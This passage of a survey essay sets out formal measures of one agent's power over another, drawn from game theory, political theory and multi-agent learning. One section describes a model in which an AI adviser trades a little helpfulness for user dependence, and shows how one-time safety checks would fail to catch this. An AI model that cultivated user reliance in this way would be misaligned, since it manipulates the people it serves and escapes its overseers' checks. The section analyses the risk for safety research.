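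If A doesn't know B's goal, B's POWER may not have a single value. Suppose B knows what it wants, but A thinks B is equally likely to want *x* or *y*. If A plays heads more often than tails, a B that wants *x* plays heads and a B that wants *y* plays tails. From A's point of view, B is then equally likely to play either, so A does equally well with any strategy. Every value of *p* is therefore part of some equilibrium, whether A wants *x* or *y*, and B's POWER can be anything from 1/2 to 1. This result depends on A thinking the two goals equally likely. If A thinks it 60% likely that B wants *x*, an A that wants *y* has to toss a fair coin, and B's POWER is 1/2.

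The same rules can lead to very different equilibria. Peleg points out that with suitable preferences, the game with two shirts can become a matching game between opponents or a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players follow their own interests and end up worse off than if neither had. The effectivity function is the same in both cases. Equilibrium therefore depends on the players' preferences, which a goal-independent measure is meant to leave out. Using equilibrium may be reasonable when we know A's goals fairly well and want to measure B's power across many possible goals for B. But as the matching game shows, we may still need to decide which equilibrium to use.

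### Threats

A threat can change what B is able to get without removing any of B's moves. Suppose A stops B on a road, demands money, and threatens to harm B if B refuses. B can pay or refuse, and A then decides whether to harm B.

| A's strategy | If B pays | If B refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never harm B | B loses the money and is safe | B keeps the money and is safe |
| Carry out the threat | B loses the money and is safe | B keeps the money and is harmed |

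B can still keep the money or stay safe, but it can no longer do both. To detect this loss, we have to describe outcomes as combinations, because the lists of B's moves and of the separate things B can have stay the same.

Even then, many goal-independent measures don't detect B's loss. B can choose between two outcomes both before and after the threat, so the number of outcomes stays the same and B's empowerment stays at 1 bit. If utilities are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the average best utility is also 2/3 both times. Inclusion doesn't rank the two sets, since each contains an outcome the other lacks, and permuted inclusion treats them as equal. We can tell that B is worse off only if we know that B would rather not be harmed.

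The same measures also fail to distinguish threats from offers. If A offers B a watch in return for the money, "pay and get nothing" becomes "pay and get a watch", so one combination replaces another, just as with the threat. We can partly recover the difference by including what B could do afterwards. B could throw the watch away, so the offer adds a combination and removes none. The threat removes the combination of keeping the money and staying safe, because B can't undo an injury, and it adds nothing new if B could already have injured itself. Set inclusion then ranks the offer as a gain and the threat as a loss, without any information about B's preferences.

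All of this assumes that A would carry out its threat. If A is bluffing, its actual strategy is never to harm B, so B's reachable set hasn't changed. B may still comply because it doesn't know this. A bluff works by changing B's beliefs, so only a measure that restricts B to the strategies it knows will work can detect the bluff.

Strangely, a binding threat can raise B's guaranteed value. Let B's utility be 1 if it keeps the money and stays safe, 0.6 if it pays and stays safe, and 0 if A harms it. Before A says anything, A could harm B whatever B does, so B's guaranteed value is 0. Suppose A now binds itself to harm B if and only if B refuses to pay. B can then guarantee itself 0.6 by paying, because the threat includes a promise not to harm B if it pays. By this measure, B is weak because A can harm it, which was already true before A made any demand.

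Whether A would carry out the threat depends on A's goals. Suppose A gains 1 from the money and loses 0.1 by harming B. In one equilibrium, A plans to harm B if B refuses, so B pays and A never has to act on the plan. But if B refused, A would gain nothing by harming it. If we require A's plan to be in A's interest even after a refusal, the only equilibrium left is one in which B refuses and A does nothing. The threat can work if A commits itself in advance or enjoys revenge.

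Turner gives an example of such a commitment in his comment on Stavrianos's post. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If B is convinced that A will tear off its own steering wheel, B has to swerve to avoid a crash, though it can still choose to drive straight on. Turner regards the ability to commit first as a kind of power over others that the definition of POWER in games doesn't try to cover. The definition starts from a strategy profile in which A's commitment is already settled, so it can measure what B can still achieve but not A's advantage from committing first.

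## How much one agent can change another's prospects

Some measures score A's effect on B directly, by comparing what happens to B when A makes different moves. They differ in the kind of effect they count, which may be a change in B's behaviour, in B's utility or in the whole course of events. They also differ in the baseline behaviour of A used for comparison.

### Changing what someone does

Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, turns the idea of getting people to do what they would not otherwise do into a difference between two probabilities. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does *x* if A does *w*, and *p*₂ the probability that B does *x* if A does not do *w*. The amount of A's power over B is then

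*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

Dahl's example is a student called Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl leaves the chance at 1%, so *M* is 0. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99%, so *M* is 0.98. *M* can also be negative. If a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request makes the son go swimming instead, the father has negative power over him. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, adds that a father who foresees this reaction can still get his way by asking for the opposite of what he wants.

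*M* covers one kind of act by A and one kind of response by B, which makes it hard to compare different people's power. Dahl can get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. He sees no good way to decide whether he or the police have more power, because no single scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability.

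In the gate example, suppose B is equally likely to have any of the six strict rankings of the outcomes. B picks *x* with probability 1/3 after Open and 1/2 after Narrow, so if A would otherwise play Open, playing Narrow has an *M* of 1/6 for B's picking *x*. This is an average over the six rankings. *M* is 1 if B ranks *z* first and *x* second, and 0 for the other five rankings.

Two conditional probabilities can also differ when A has no influence on B. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an informal and unreviewed post, describes a game in which a referee tosses a coin, every player shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. The players who shout "heads" always win, although their shouting doesn't affect the result. Suppose A always shouts just before B, and B listens only to the referee. B is certain to shout "heads" if A does and certain not to otherwise, so *M* is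 1. Dahl requires that A's act comes first and that A and B have some connection, but he deliberately avoids the question of causation. To rule out such cases, we have to read *p*₁ and *p*₂ as how likely B would be to shout "heads" if we changed A's act and left everything else alone.

### What it costs to comply or refuse

Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, objects to measuring power only by its effect on B's behaviour. He adds what it costs A to exert the influence and what it would cost B to refuse. In a simple case, we can write these as

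cost to A = *u*_A(not doing *w*) − *u*_A(doing *w*), with B's response held fixed,

cost to B of refusing = *u*_B(complying) − *u*_B(refusing), given that A does *w*.

Suppose reading the book lowers Jones's utility by 2 units and failing the course lowers it by 10. Under Dahl's threat, refusing leaves Jones 8 units worse off than complying, and Dahl loses almost nothing by making the threat. Another lecturer instead offers Jones private lessons for reading the book. The lessons raise Jones's utility by 3 and lower the lecturer's by 5, so refusing leaves Jones only 1 unit worse off than complying. If both methods raise the chance of reading from 1% to 99%, *M* is 0.98 for each. But the second lecturer gives up much more utility than Dahl, and the second lecturer's influence would disappear if the book were somewhat longer.

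We can calculate each person's loss on their own utility scale, so we don't have to compare Jones's utility with the lecturer's, but we need to know what Jones wants.

*M* can also be 0 when A does B great harm. A traveller who would never hand over money to a robber doesn't change their behaviour when threatened, but may still be badly hurt. To count this harm, we have to measure how much A can change B's utility. Riker reports that the sociologist Georg Karlsson measured this as the highest utility B can end up with minus the lowest, when A varies its act and B responds as well as it can. If B wants only *x* in the gate example, B gets 1 after Open and 1/3 after Shut, so A's power over B is 2/3.

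Power over another agent can be absent from a whole group, unlike power to affect outcomes. In Riker's example, three people have equal chances of influencing an outcome but no chance of influencing each other. The Shapley-Shubik index gives each person 1/3, while Karlsson's and Dahl's measures give 0 for every pair.

### One hostile move

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, propose a similar measure for teams of artificial agents that learn to work together. They call it one-step adversarial power. The power of agent *j* over agent *i* in a given state is

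*i*'s expected return if *j* acts as usual − *i*'s expected return if *j* first takes the action that is worst for *i*.

After this one action, *j* goes back to its usual strategy, and all other agents follow theirs throughout. The measure therefore shows how much *i* could lose if, for just one step, *j* breaks down, falls under an attacker's control or has a reason to do harm.

Li and Dennis illustrate it with a game in which two players each choose X, Y or Z at the same time. A player who chooses Z always gets 0. X and Y give the following payoffs.

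| Your action | Your payoff if the other plays X or Y | Your payoff if the other plays Z | Other's power over you |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A player who cares only about its payoff chooses X. Li and Dennis instead have each player maximise its payoff minus λ times the other's power over it. X is then worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so the player switches to Y when λ is above 1/3. In this game, λ can be read as the probability that the other player attacks, since X would then have an expected payoff of 3(1 − λ) = 3 − 3λ. Switching to Y therefore makes sense if we expect an attack more than one time in three.

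An attack on a player who chooses X also lowers the attacker's payoff by 3, because both players end up with 0. Harsanyi wanted to include this kind of loss. Li and Dennis's measure leaves it out because a broken or hijacked partner won't be deterred by its own losses.

In a larger version of the game, players can choose among five levels of caution.

| Level of caution | Usual payoff | Payoff if attacked | Other's power | Best choice when λ is |
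| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 5 | Below 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Above 1 |

Each further unit of protection requires a larger sacrifice than the last. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gives up 0.5 and reduces the other agent's power by 2.5, while moving from level 4 to level 5 gives up the same amount but reduces it by only 0.5.

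The measure is zero when harm is unavoidable. If every action open to *j* reduces *i*'s payoff by 10, then *j* affects *i* but can't make *i* worse off than usual. Li and Dennis give a game in which one player gets −10, −9 or −8 depending only on its own choice. The other player has no power over that player, however bad these payoffs are.

This seems right when *j* has no better action available, but the measure is also zero when *j* could help and usually chooses the worst action. For example, a jailer who always keeps the cell locked has no one-step power over the prisoner, because the jailer's usual action is already the worst one for the prisoner. Similarly, if A always plays Shut and B wants only *x*, A's one-step power is 0, while Karlsson's measure still gives 2/3. One-step power suits teams whose members normally help each other, which is the case Li and Dennis had in mind.

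Li and Dennis prove that a team whose members all make this trade-off between payoff and power always has an equilibrium. The standard theorem about Nash equilibria doesn't apply directly, because payoffs depend on the players' strategies as well as their actions. They solve this by building another game in which an adversary sometimes takes control of a player's partner for one step.

They also require players to make the trade-off again in every state. If players limited others' power over them only at the start, a player that failed would use up the single hostile move that the calculation allows. The others would then trust it more than before, and start to rely on it completely.

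### Sharing a pot

Li and Dennis tested the idea in a version of the computer game Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup from either three onions or three tomatoes. One cook can reach only the onions and the other only the tomatoes. They share a nearby pot, and each has a private pot further away. Neither cook can remove ingredients from a pot, so either can ruin a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient.

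In 105 steps, the cooks can make nine soups if one uses the shared pot and the other uses a private pot. They can make eight if both use private pots, and seven if they form an assembly line at the shared pot. The nine-soup arrangement is risky because the cook with the private pot walks past the other's soup.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two methods that take power into account. PRIM subtracts the partner's power from the reward at every step. SBPR makes the partner hostile on a random fraction λ of training steps. The reported results use λ = 0.25.

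| Training | Reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |

The power figures are sums over all steps, so they can exceed the reward. PRIM reduced each cook's power over the other by about 60% and the reward by about a tenth. These are averages of only five runs, and power varied a lot between them. The standard deviation for the first cook was 47.9 under ordinary training and 40.3 under SBPR.

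The methods differed more when mistakes were catastrophic. In another version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000, and λ was 0.0001. PRIM reached a reward of 94.2 and kept power at 138 and 132. Ordinary training reached 104.7, with power of about 140,000 and 242,000. SBPR did no better, with power of about 297,000 and 78,000, because a hostile act that occurs once in 10,000 steps gives the cooks little to learn from. PRIM considers the worst act at every step, but it needs a simulator that can go back and try a different action. Because the two cooks shared all rewards, the experiments don't show what would happen between agents whose interests conflict.

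### Harm that takes two moves

Suppose B uses a bridge that rests on two bolts, either of which is enough to hold it up. Crossing is worth 10 to B. A normally leaves the bolts alone but could remove one each day. If A removes one bolt today and then behaves as usual, the bridge stays up and B loses nothing, so A's one-step power is 0. But A could bring the bridge down in two days. Once the first bolt is out, A's one-step power rises to 10, and by then it may be too late for B to find another route.

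Li and Dennis leave hostile plans that take several steps to future work. A guaranteed value, calculated for the worst that A could do over the whole game, would count both bolts from the start. But it would also count every other long plan, however unlikely. The one-step measure works best when we expect brief failures and can correct each one before the next.

The measure also relies on *i*'s actual reward, so to use it in the gate example without knowing B's goal, we have to consider many possible goals, as POWER does.

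### An obstructor who knows what B wants

Suppose A's usual move is Open and B wants exactly one outcome, which is equally likely to be *x*, *y* or *z*. B gets utility 1 from that outcome and 0 from the others. After Open, B always gets the outcome it wants, so its loss when A makes another move is 1 minus its chance of getting that outcome after that move.

| What B wants | Loss from Narrow | Loss from Shut | Worst loss |
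| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x* | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| *y* | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| *z* | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 2/3 | 7/9 |

An obstructor that knows B's goal plays Narrow when B wants *z* and Shut otherwise, which lowers B's prospects by 7/9 on average. An obstructor that doesn't know the goal has to play the same way for all three goals. It can lower B's prospects by at most 2/3 on average, by always playing Shut. Randomising between Narrow and Shut doesn't help it, because the average reduction then lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

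In symbols, let *d*(*a*, *u*) be B's loss when A plays *a* and B has utility function *u*. The two measures are

informed obstructor: E[max over *a* of *d*(*a*, *u*)],

ignorant obstructor: max over *a* of E[*d*(*a*, *u*)].

The informed obstructor chooses its move after learning the goal *u*, so we find the effect of the worst move for each goal and then average over goals. The ignorant obstructor chooses without knowing *u*, so we average each move's effect over all goals and then find the worst move. The informed obstructor's average effect is never smaller, because it can always ignore what it knows.

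Here the difference is 1/9, and it comes entirely from cases where B wants *z*. In those cases, B has a one-in-three chance of success if A doesn't know its goal and no chance if A does. A only needs to know whether B wants *z*. If A is unsure, Narrow lowers B's chance of success more than Shut does only when A thinks it more than two-thirds likely that B wants *z*.

With independent utilities uniform between 0 and 1, the gap is smaller, with average losses of 0.264 and 0.25, because Shut is the most harmful move against five out of six B's and the others lose only about 0.08 more from Narrow than from Shut. In other games, the gap can be almost as large as we like. Suppose a librarian can lock away one of 100 books and a reader wants exactly one of them. A librarian who knows which book the reader wants can always lock it away, while one who doesn't know has a 1 in 100 chance of picking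 it.

The choice between the two measures depends on what A can find out. A legislature that passes one rule for everyone is closer to the ignorant obstructor, while an official who reads each person's application before deciding is closer to the informed one. An ignorant obstructor can become informed during the game. If B must take several steps towards *z* before A moves, those steps may reveal B's goal. Keeping the goal secret then protects B, even though it gives B no new options.

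Both measures still need a distribution over goals. We could avoid this by reporting the worst loss for each goal separately (here 2/3, 2/3 and 1), but then we couldn't always say whether one game gives A more power than another.

### Compared with what?

All these figures use Open as the baseline. If A usually plays Shut, the informed obstructor can do extra harm only to a B that wants *z*, whose chance of success falls from 1/3 to 0, so the average loss is 1/9. The ignorant obstructor can do no worse than keep playing Shut. A has the same three moves in both cases, but its power to harm B almost disappears because B already fares badly. A has the power to help B instead. Karlsson's measure counts both harm and help, and averages 7/9 whatever A usually does.

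We might use A's inaction as the baseline instead of its habits. In the gate example, the result would then depend on whether the gate stays open or shut until A acts. A third possible baseline is what would happen without A. These three baselines can give different answers. For example, a ferryman might refuse to carry B across a river. The crossing is worth 1 to B, the ferryman normally agrees, and nobody else may land there. Without the ferryman, someone else would have run a ferry on seven days out of ten. The refusal leaves B worse off by 1 compared with the ferryman's habit, by 0 compared with his inaction, and by 0.7 on average compared with his absence.

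| Baseline | B's expected utility at the baseline | B's loss from the refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ferryman's usual behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| The ferryman does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| There is no ferryman | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Usual behaviour seems the right baseline for judging how much B can rely on the ferryman. Inaction fits the view that the ferryman owes B nothing. Absence measures what B loses because this person, rather than someone else, holds the landing rights, but it is the hardest baseline to estimate because we have to imagine who would have taken the ferryman's place.

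Dahl faced a practical version of this problem. He wanted to compare how often the US Senate passes a bill when a given senator works for it, works against it or does nothing. If the probabilities of passage are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the senator's power is *p*₁ − *p*₃ when supporting a bill and *p*₃ − *p*₂ when opposing one. The sum is *p*₁ − *p*₂, so the baseline *p*₃ drops out. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the sum is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

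In a study of 34 senators, Dahl and his colleagues took each senator's final vote as a sign of what he or she had done beforehand, because nobody had recorded what senators did before each vote. But a senator who merely guessed which side would win and voted with it would then get the highest possible score. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon, and it is another example of the difference between changing an outcome and being associated with it.

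*A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023) measures how much outcomes change when a player's preferences change, so it doesn't need a default action. This works well for finding out whose wishes shape a law, but less well for a ferryman who would carry B across out of habit, whatever his preferences, even though he could stop at any time.

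### An adviser who can only talk

Oberman studies an adviser, such as an AI assistant, that affects the world only when a person follows its advice, which happens with probability ε. He sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting.

- It must not depend on a distribution over possible goals.
- It must measure steering and leave out luck.
- It must be zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and equal the power of an agent acting directly when the person always complies.
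- It must allow us to subtract one situation from another and get a single number for the person's loss.

No single quantity does all this in his model, so he uses guaranteed values for the person and deviation from the person's default course for the adviser. The deviation is the distance between the occupancy measures with and without the adviser, which is the largest difference in the share of discounted time they assign to any set of state-action pairs. The adviser's power is the greatest deviation its messages can produce.

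In the example with the hard and easy tasks, if ε is 0.19 and the adviser always recommends the easy one, the person spends 19% of the time on it instead of none, so the deviation is 0.19. This is close to Dahl's measure, if what the person would "otherwise" do is their default course. Calculating the deviation doesn't require knowing anyone's goals, but it counts help and harm equally and doesn't reflect how different the results are. Sending someone to a slightly different café on 5% of days produces the same deviation as sending them to a casino equally often.

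To measure harm, Oberman brings in the utility function the person had at the start. His disempowerment index is the value the person could have attained alone at the start, minus the expected value of their position now, given the adviser's actual messages. It has three parts:

disempowerment = displacement + channel loss − credit for benevolence.

Suppose a person could have attained 10 alone at the start. The adviser has since steered them into a position from which they could attain only 8 alone, so the displacement is 2. Because they now rely on the adviser, they can guarantee only 6 if it turns hostile, so the channel loss is 2. But the adviser is fairly helpful, and with its actual messages they can attain 7, so the credit is 1. The index is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, which is the fall from 10 to 7.

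The parts of the index are more informative than the total. For example, an adviser that always recommends what the person would have done anyway has an index of 0, however large the channel loss is, because the credit cancels the loss. The index is negative if the advice leaves the person better off than they would have been alone.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

In Oberman's model, the adviser can increase its own influence. Its reward in each round is the person's approval, which rises with ε because people who already rely on an adviser question it less. The adviser can either give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. The message lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. Each unit of ε adds 1 to approval in every later round, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

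If the person starts with no reliance, one such message raises ε from 0 to 0.01. In a session of *n* rounds, it earns the adviser

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹).

This comes to 0.097 for 15 rounds and 0.102 for 16. The adviser gives up 0.1 to build reliance, so doing so is worthwhile over 16 rounds but not over 15. If a reset wipes out the person's reliance after every 15 rounds, the adviser's best policy is to always answer.

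The threshold is sharp, but crossing it has little effect on the person. In a 16-round session, the adviser does best by sending one such message at the start, since a second would earn only 0.096, so the person's reliance stops at 1%. In an unlimited relationship, the same adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds and stops at about 47%. With a discount factor of 0.99, it continues to about 90%. With a factor below about 0.91, it never starts. An adviser with the same rewards can be nearly harmless in short sessions and take over much of a person's behaviour in long ones.

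Oberman uses this to criticise safety checks carried out only once, before anyone uses the system. For example, every message would pass a check that it shifts the person's behaviour by no more than their current ε, because the person follows advice only with probability ε. Messages would keep passing even as ε grew. A permanent cap on ε limits the channel loss but not the displacement. Suppose following a certain piece of advice once puts the person in a bad position they can never leave. Even if they follow advice only 5% of the time, an adviser that repeats it for 50 rounds has a 92% chance of getting them there.

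The model makes some strong assumptions. One number represents the person's reliance on all topics, and good advice builds no more reliance than bad advice does. The person either follows the advice or ignores it, so the model doesn't cover a driver who hears "turn left", guesses that there is traffic ahead and finds a third route.

The baseline is a problem here too, because the index always compares the person with how they would have done alone at the start, and people lose skills they don't use. After a year of following directions, a driver may no longer know the way. Resetting reliance doesn't bring that knowledge back, and Oberman leaves this loss out of the index.

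### Changing what someone wants

An adviser may also change the person's goals, but Oberman leaves the study of this to future work. He relates an adviser's possible effects to three accounts of power in political theory. Dahl's account concerns what people do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that the powerful can also keep options off the agenda, which corresponds to a fall in what people can guarantee. Lukes added that the powerful can shape what people want, so that they have no complaint.

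Suppose B originally wants *z* in the gate example, and A persuades B to want *x* and then plays Open. B's reachable set is still the full triangle, so comparing sets by inclusion shows no loss. POWER, empowerment and guaranteed values are also unchanged, because none of them depends on which goal B has. Oberman's index doesn't detect the change either, because it assumes that the person continues to act on their original utility function. Dahl's measure does detect it, because B would have picked *z* without the persuasion and now picks *x*, so *M* for picking *x* is 1.

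In *Power Relations in Game Theory*, De Luca (2023) represents this kind of influence as the weight that A's utility has in B's goals. Influence can pass through other people, so if A's goals make up half of B's, and B's make up half of C's, then A's make up a quarter of C's.

De Luca applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners confess, each gets five years. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets six years. A prisoner who cares only about its own sentence does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If B comes to care equally about both sentences while A still cares only about its own, B stays silent and A confesses, so B gets six years and A goes free. Any weight above 1/6 on A's sentence is enough to keep B silent.

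| | Both confess | B stays silent, A confesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's sentence | 5 years | 6 years |
| A's sentence | 5 years | 0 years |
| B's original utility | −5 | −6 |
| B's new utility | −5 | −3 |

B still has the same two choices, and they carry the same sentences. B is a year worse off by its original goals but better off by its new ones.

If we always judge B's prospects by B's original goals, we can detect when A has manipulated B into wanting what suits A. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and by this standard a doctor who persuades a contented smoker to quit would count as having made the smoker worse off. If we use the new goals instead, a cult that teaches its members to enjoy giving it their money would count as having made them better off. Dahl's measure doesn't require us to choose between the original and new goals, but it gives the doctor and the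 cult the same score if they change people's behaviour equally often.

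## When one agent's power comes at another's expense

The measures in the last section show how much A can take away from B, but not whether A gains by it. When A plays Shut in the gate example, B loses every choice, but A gains none, because a random draw settles the outcome. In other games, A can gain control over something only if B loses it.

### Zero-sum and variable-sum power

Political theorists call power zero-sum if one agent's gain always means an equal loss for others, and variable-sum if everyone can gain or lose power together. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) finds the zero-sum view in many times and places. Benedict Anderson described an old Javanese belief that the universe contains a fixed amount of power, so gathering it in one place drains it from elsewhere. Machiavelli thought that the senate and people of Rome could both gain power only by conquering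 someone else. In 1975, the international relations theorist Robert Gilpin wrote that two states can both grow richer, but one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss. Riker admitted that people in a democracy have common interests, but he advised analysts to ignore them and treat politics as pure conflict, so they could study precisely how to win.

Read argues that the zero-sum view can't explain relationships that mix conflict with cooperation, such as democratic competition under agreed rules. He adds that familiar definitions of power don't imply the zero-sum view. Hobbes's definition, "means to obtain some future good", doesn't mention other people. Hobbes expected one person's power to come at another's expense because he was imagining people who compete for scarce goods without trust or enforceable laws. Whether this remains true once they have a government is a separate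 question.

Part of the disagreement seems to be about what to measure. In an earlier work, Hobbes wrote that opposed powers cancel out, so that a person's power is only its excess over a rival's. If A's excess over B is 5, then B's excess over A is −5, so the two add up to zero. Similarly, John Mearsheimer holds that states try to maximise their share of world power, and shares always add up to 100%. The ability to bring about outcomes has no fixed total. Two villages that build a bridge between them can both do more than before, although each still has half of their combined power. Relative power is zero-sum by definition, but a fall in an agent's relative power doesn't mean that the agent has lost any ability.

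### When goals are opposed

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number *c* however they play. A player's POWER is its best expected reward against the others' strategies, averaged over its possible goals. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWERs in such a game add up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only at a Nash equilibrium.

The proof compares what each player could get with what it does get. Let σ be the players' strategies. For every player *i*,

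POWER(*i*, σ) ≥ *i*'s expected reward under σ,

because *i* could always keep playing as it does. The two sides are equal only if *i* already plays a best reply for every goal it might have. Adding up these inequalities gives

sum of all POWERs ≥ sum of all expected rewards = *c*.

The sum equals *c* only if no player could do better by changing only its own play, so σ must be a Nash equilibrium. The sum exceeds *c* by the total of what each player could gain by changing its own play while the others keep theirs.

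In the matching game, suppose that B gets 1 if the players match and A gets 1 if they don't, so *c* is 1.

| How often A plays heads | How often B plays heads | A's POWER | B's POWER | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | Always | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If both always play heads, B wins. But A would win by switching to tails, so A's POWER is also 1, and the sum is 2. The sum counts the same round twice, once as B's win and once as the win A could have had. When both toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy, and the sum falls to 1. Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners at chess. A perfect player could take over either side and win, so both beginners have the power to win, although they can't both win.

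In the comments on Stavrianos's post, a reader objected that the result was obvious, because when one player gets better at a constant-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner answered that he had not believed the theorem at first. He had expected the players' POWERs in such a game to always add up to the constant, and they don't. He also valued a proof that used the same notion of power as his single-agent results. The reader thought Turner's first intuition was about whether a player will win, whereas POWER measures how well the player could do if everyone else stayed the same. The reader admitted missing this distinction at first and became somewhat more interested in the result.

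Stavrianos suggests that players' combined POWER tends to fall as they improve, because each loses the chance to exploit the others' mistakes. This holds when improving means becoming harder to exploit, but not always when it means playing better against present opponents. Suppose A plays heads 70% of the time and B tosses a fair coin. B can raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 by always playing heads. This makes B easy to exploit, so A's POWER rises from 0.5 to 1, and their combined POWER rises from 1.2 to 1.7.

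The theorem implies a trade-off when we compare two games with the same constant and assume equilibrium in both. For example, letting B see A's move before choosing raises B's POWER from 0.5 to 1 and lowers A's from 0.5 to 0. Otherwise, both players can gain POWER, as they do when both change from tossing coins to always playing heads. With three or more players, the trade-off means that if one player gains, at least one other loses, but not necessarily all the others.

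The assumption about goals is strong because rewards must add up to *c* for every combination of goals the players might have. With two players, this means A always wants the opposite of what B wants. The theorem averages over each player's possible goals, but it assumes we know how those goals are related.

### When goals are shared, or partly shared

At the other extreme, all players receive the same reward. Stavrianos suspects that this maximizes the sum of their POWERs, giving each player as much POWER as if everyone else were trying to help it. This can fail if the players don't coordinate. Suppose A and B both want a match and both toss fair coins. Each has a POWER of 0.5, because neither can raise the chance of a match alone, so the sum is 1 rather than 2. This happens even though their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. At any equilibrium, players with identical rewards have identical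 POWERs, because each one's POWER equals the reward they share. If they move to a better equilibrium, they all gain equally.

Stavrianos hoped to connect the two extremes with a measure of how similar the players' rewards are, perhaps a correlation. The matching game suggests that the relation may not be smooth. Suppose B wants a match, while A wants a match with probability *r* and a mismatch otherwise. Only A knows which it wants. If *r* is below 1/2, B can't settle on either heads or tails, because A would more often be trying to avoid a match than to make one. In equilibrium, B has to toss a fair coin, and the POWERs add up to 1, just as if A were always an opponent.

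If *r* is above 1/2, there is also an equilibrium in which B always plays heads, and A plays heads if it wants a match and tails if it doesn't. A then always gets what it wants, and B does so with probability *r*, so their POWERs add up to 1 + *r*. Combined POWER can jump from 1 to just over 1.5 as *r* passes 1/2. It depends both on how often the players' goals agree and on what they know about each other's goals. If B knew A's goal in advance, they could coordinate whenever their goals agreed, even if this seldom happened.

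### Two agents in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) studies the relation by simulating two agents in a maze with 31 cells. One agent, H, represents a human, and the other, A, represents an AI system. H first learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions while A moves at random. H's policies then stay fixed, and A learns the best policy against them for each of its own reward functions. This is meant to represent an AI system that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed by comparison.

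For every pair of positions, Harris and Suo calculated how well each agent does on average over the reward functions. They call both averages POWER, although H's average uses the policies it learned earlier, which are no longer the best it could follow. They then correlated the two agents' POWERs across all pairs of positions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents value the same situations, and a negative correlation would mean that situations good for one tend to be bad for the other. The two agents' reward functions were independent throughout.

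| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even though the two agents' goals are unrelated. H generally has more POWER when A is in a dead end than when A is at a junction.

Preventing the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lose POWER when they are adjacent, because each blocks one of the other's moves. This gives them a common interest in staying apart, which makes the correlation less negative. Far-sighted agents can gain from blocking each other. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner, and A's POWER is highest when H is inside it and A is close enough to block the exit. H's POWER is low there. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage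 appeared rather suddenly when the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

In a smaller grid with nine cells, the correlation depended on how often the agents had the same reward function. It was about −0.5 when their reward functions were always independent and 1 when they were always identical. It was zero when the reward functions were identical in about a fifth of the draws and independent in the rest.

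These results depend heavily on what the agents' goals can be about. Harris and Suo drew a separate random reward for every combination of H's and A's positions, so H cares where A is, and each time A moves, the reward for every cell H might move to changes. If each agent cared only about its own position and the two could share a cell, H's POWER would depend only on H's position and A's only on A's, so the correlation across all pairs of positions would be exactly zero. The figures of −0.54 and −0.32 come entirely from giving each agent random preferences about the other's position. When the agents can block each other, some conflict would probably remain without such preferences, but the experiments don't separate the effect of blocking from the effect of the preferences.

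Harris and Suo describe their findings as examples rather than a systematic study. They point out that real rewards are sparser than the ones they used. If H cared about only a few situations, A would disturb what matters to H less often.

### An assistant that serves one person

An agent can also weaken one person while trying to help another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI assistant that serves a user while a bystander is present. All three share a grid of 25 cells with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which moves when they reach it.

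Yang and colleagues trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, here the information that the user's actions carry about where the user will be three steps later. They trained another kind to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither objective took the bystander into account. To measure the harm, the researchers added up the bystander's empowerment over a run. They say that a trained assistant disempowers the bystander if this total is lower than it is with an assistant that acts at random.

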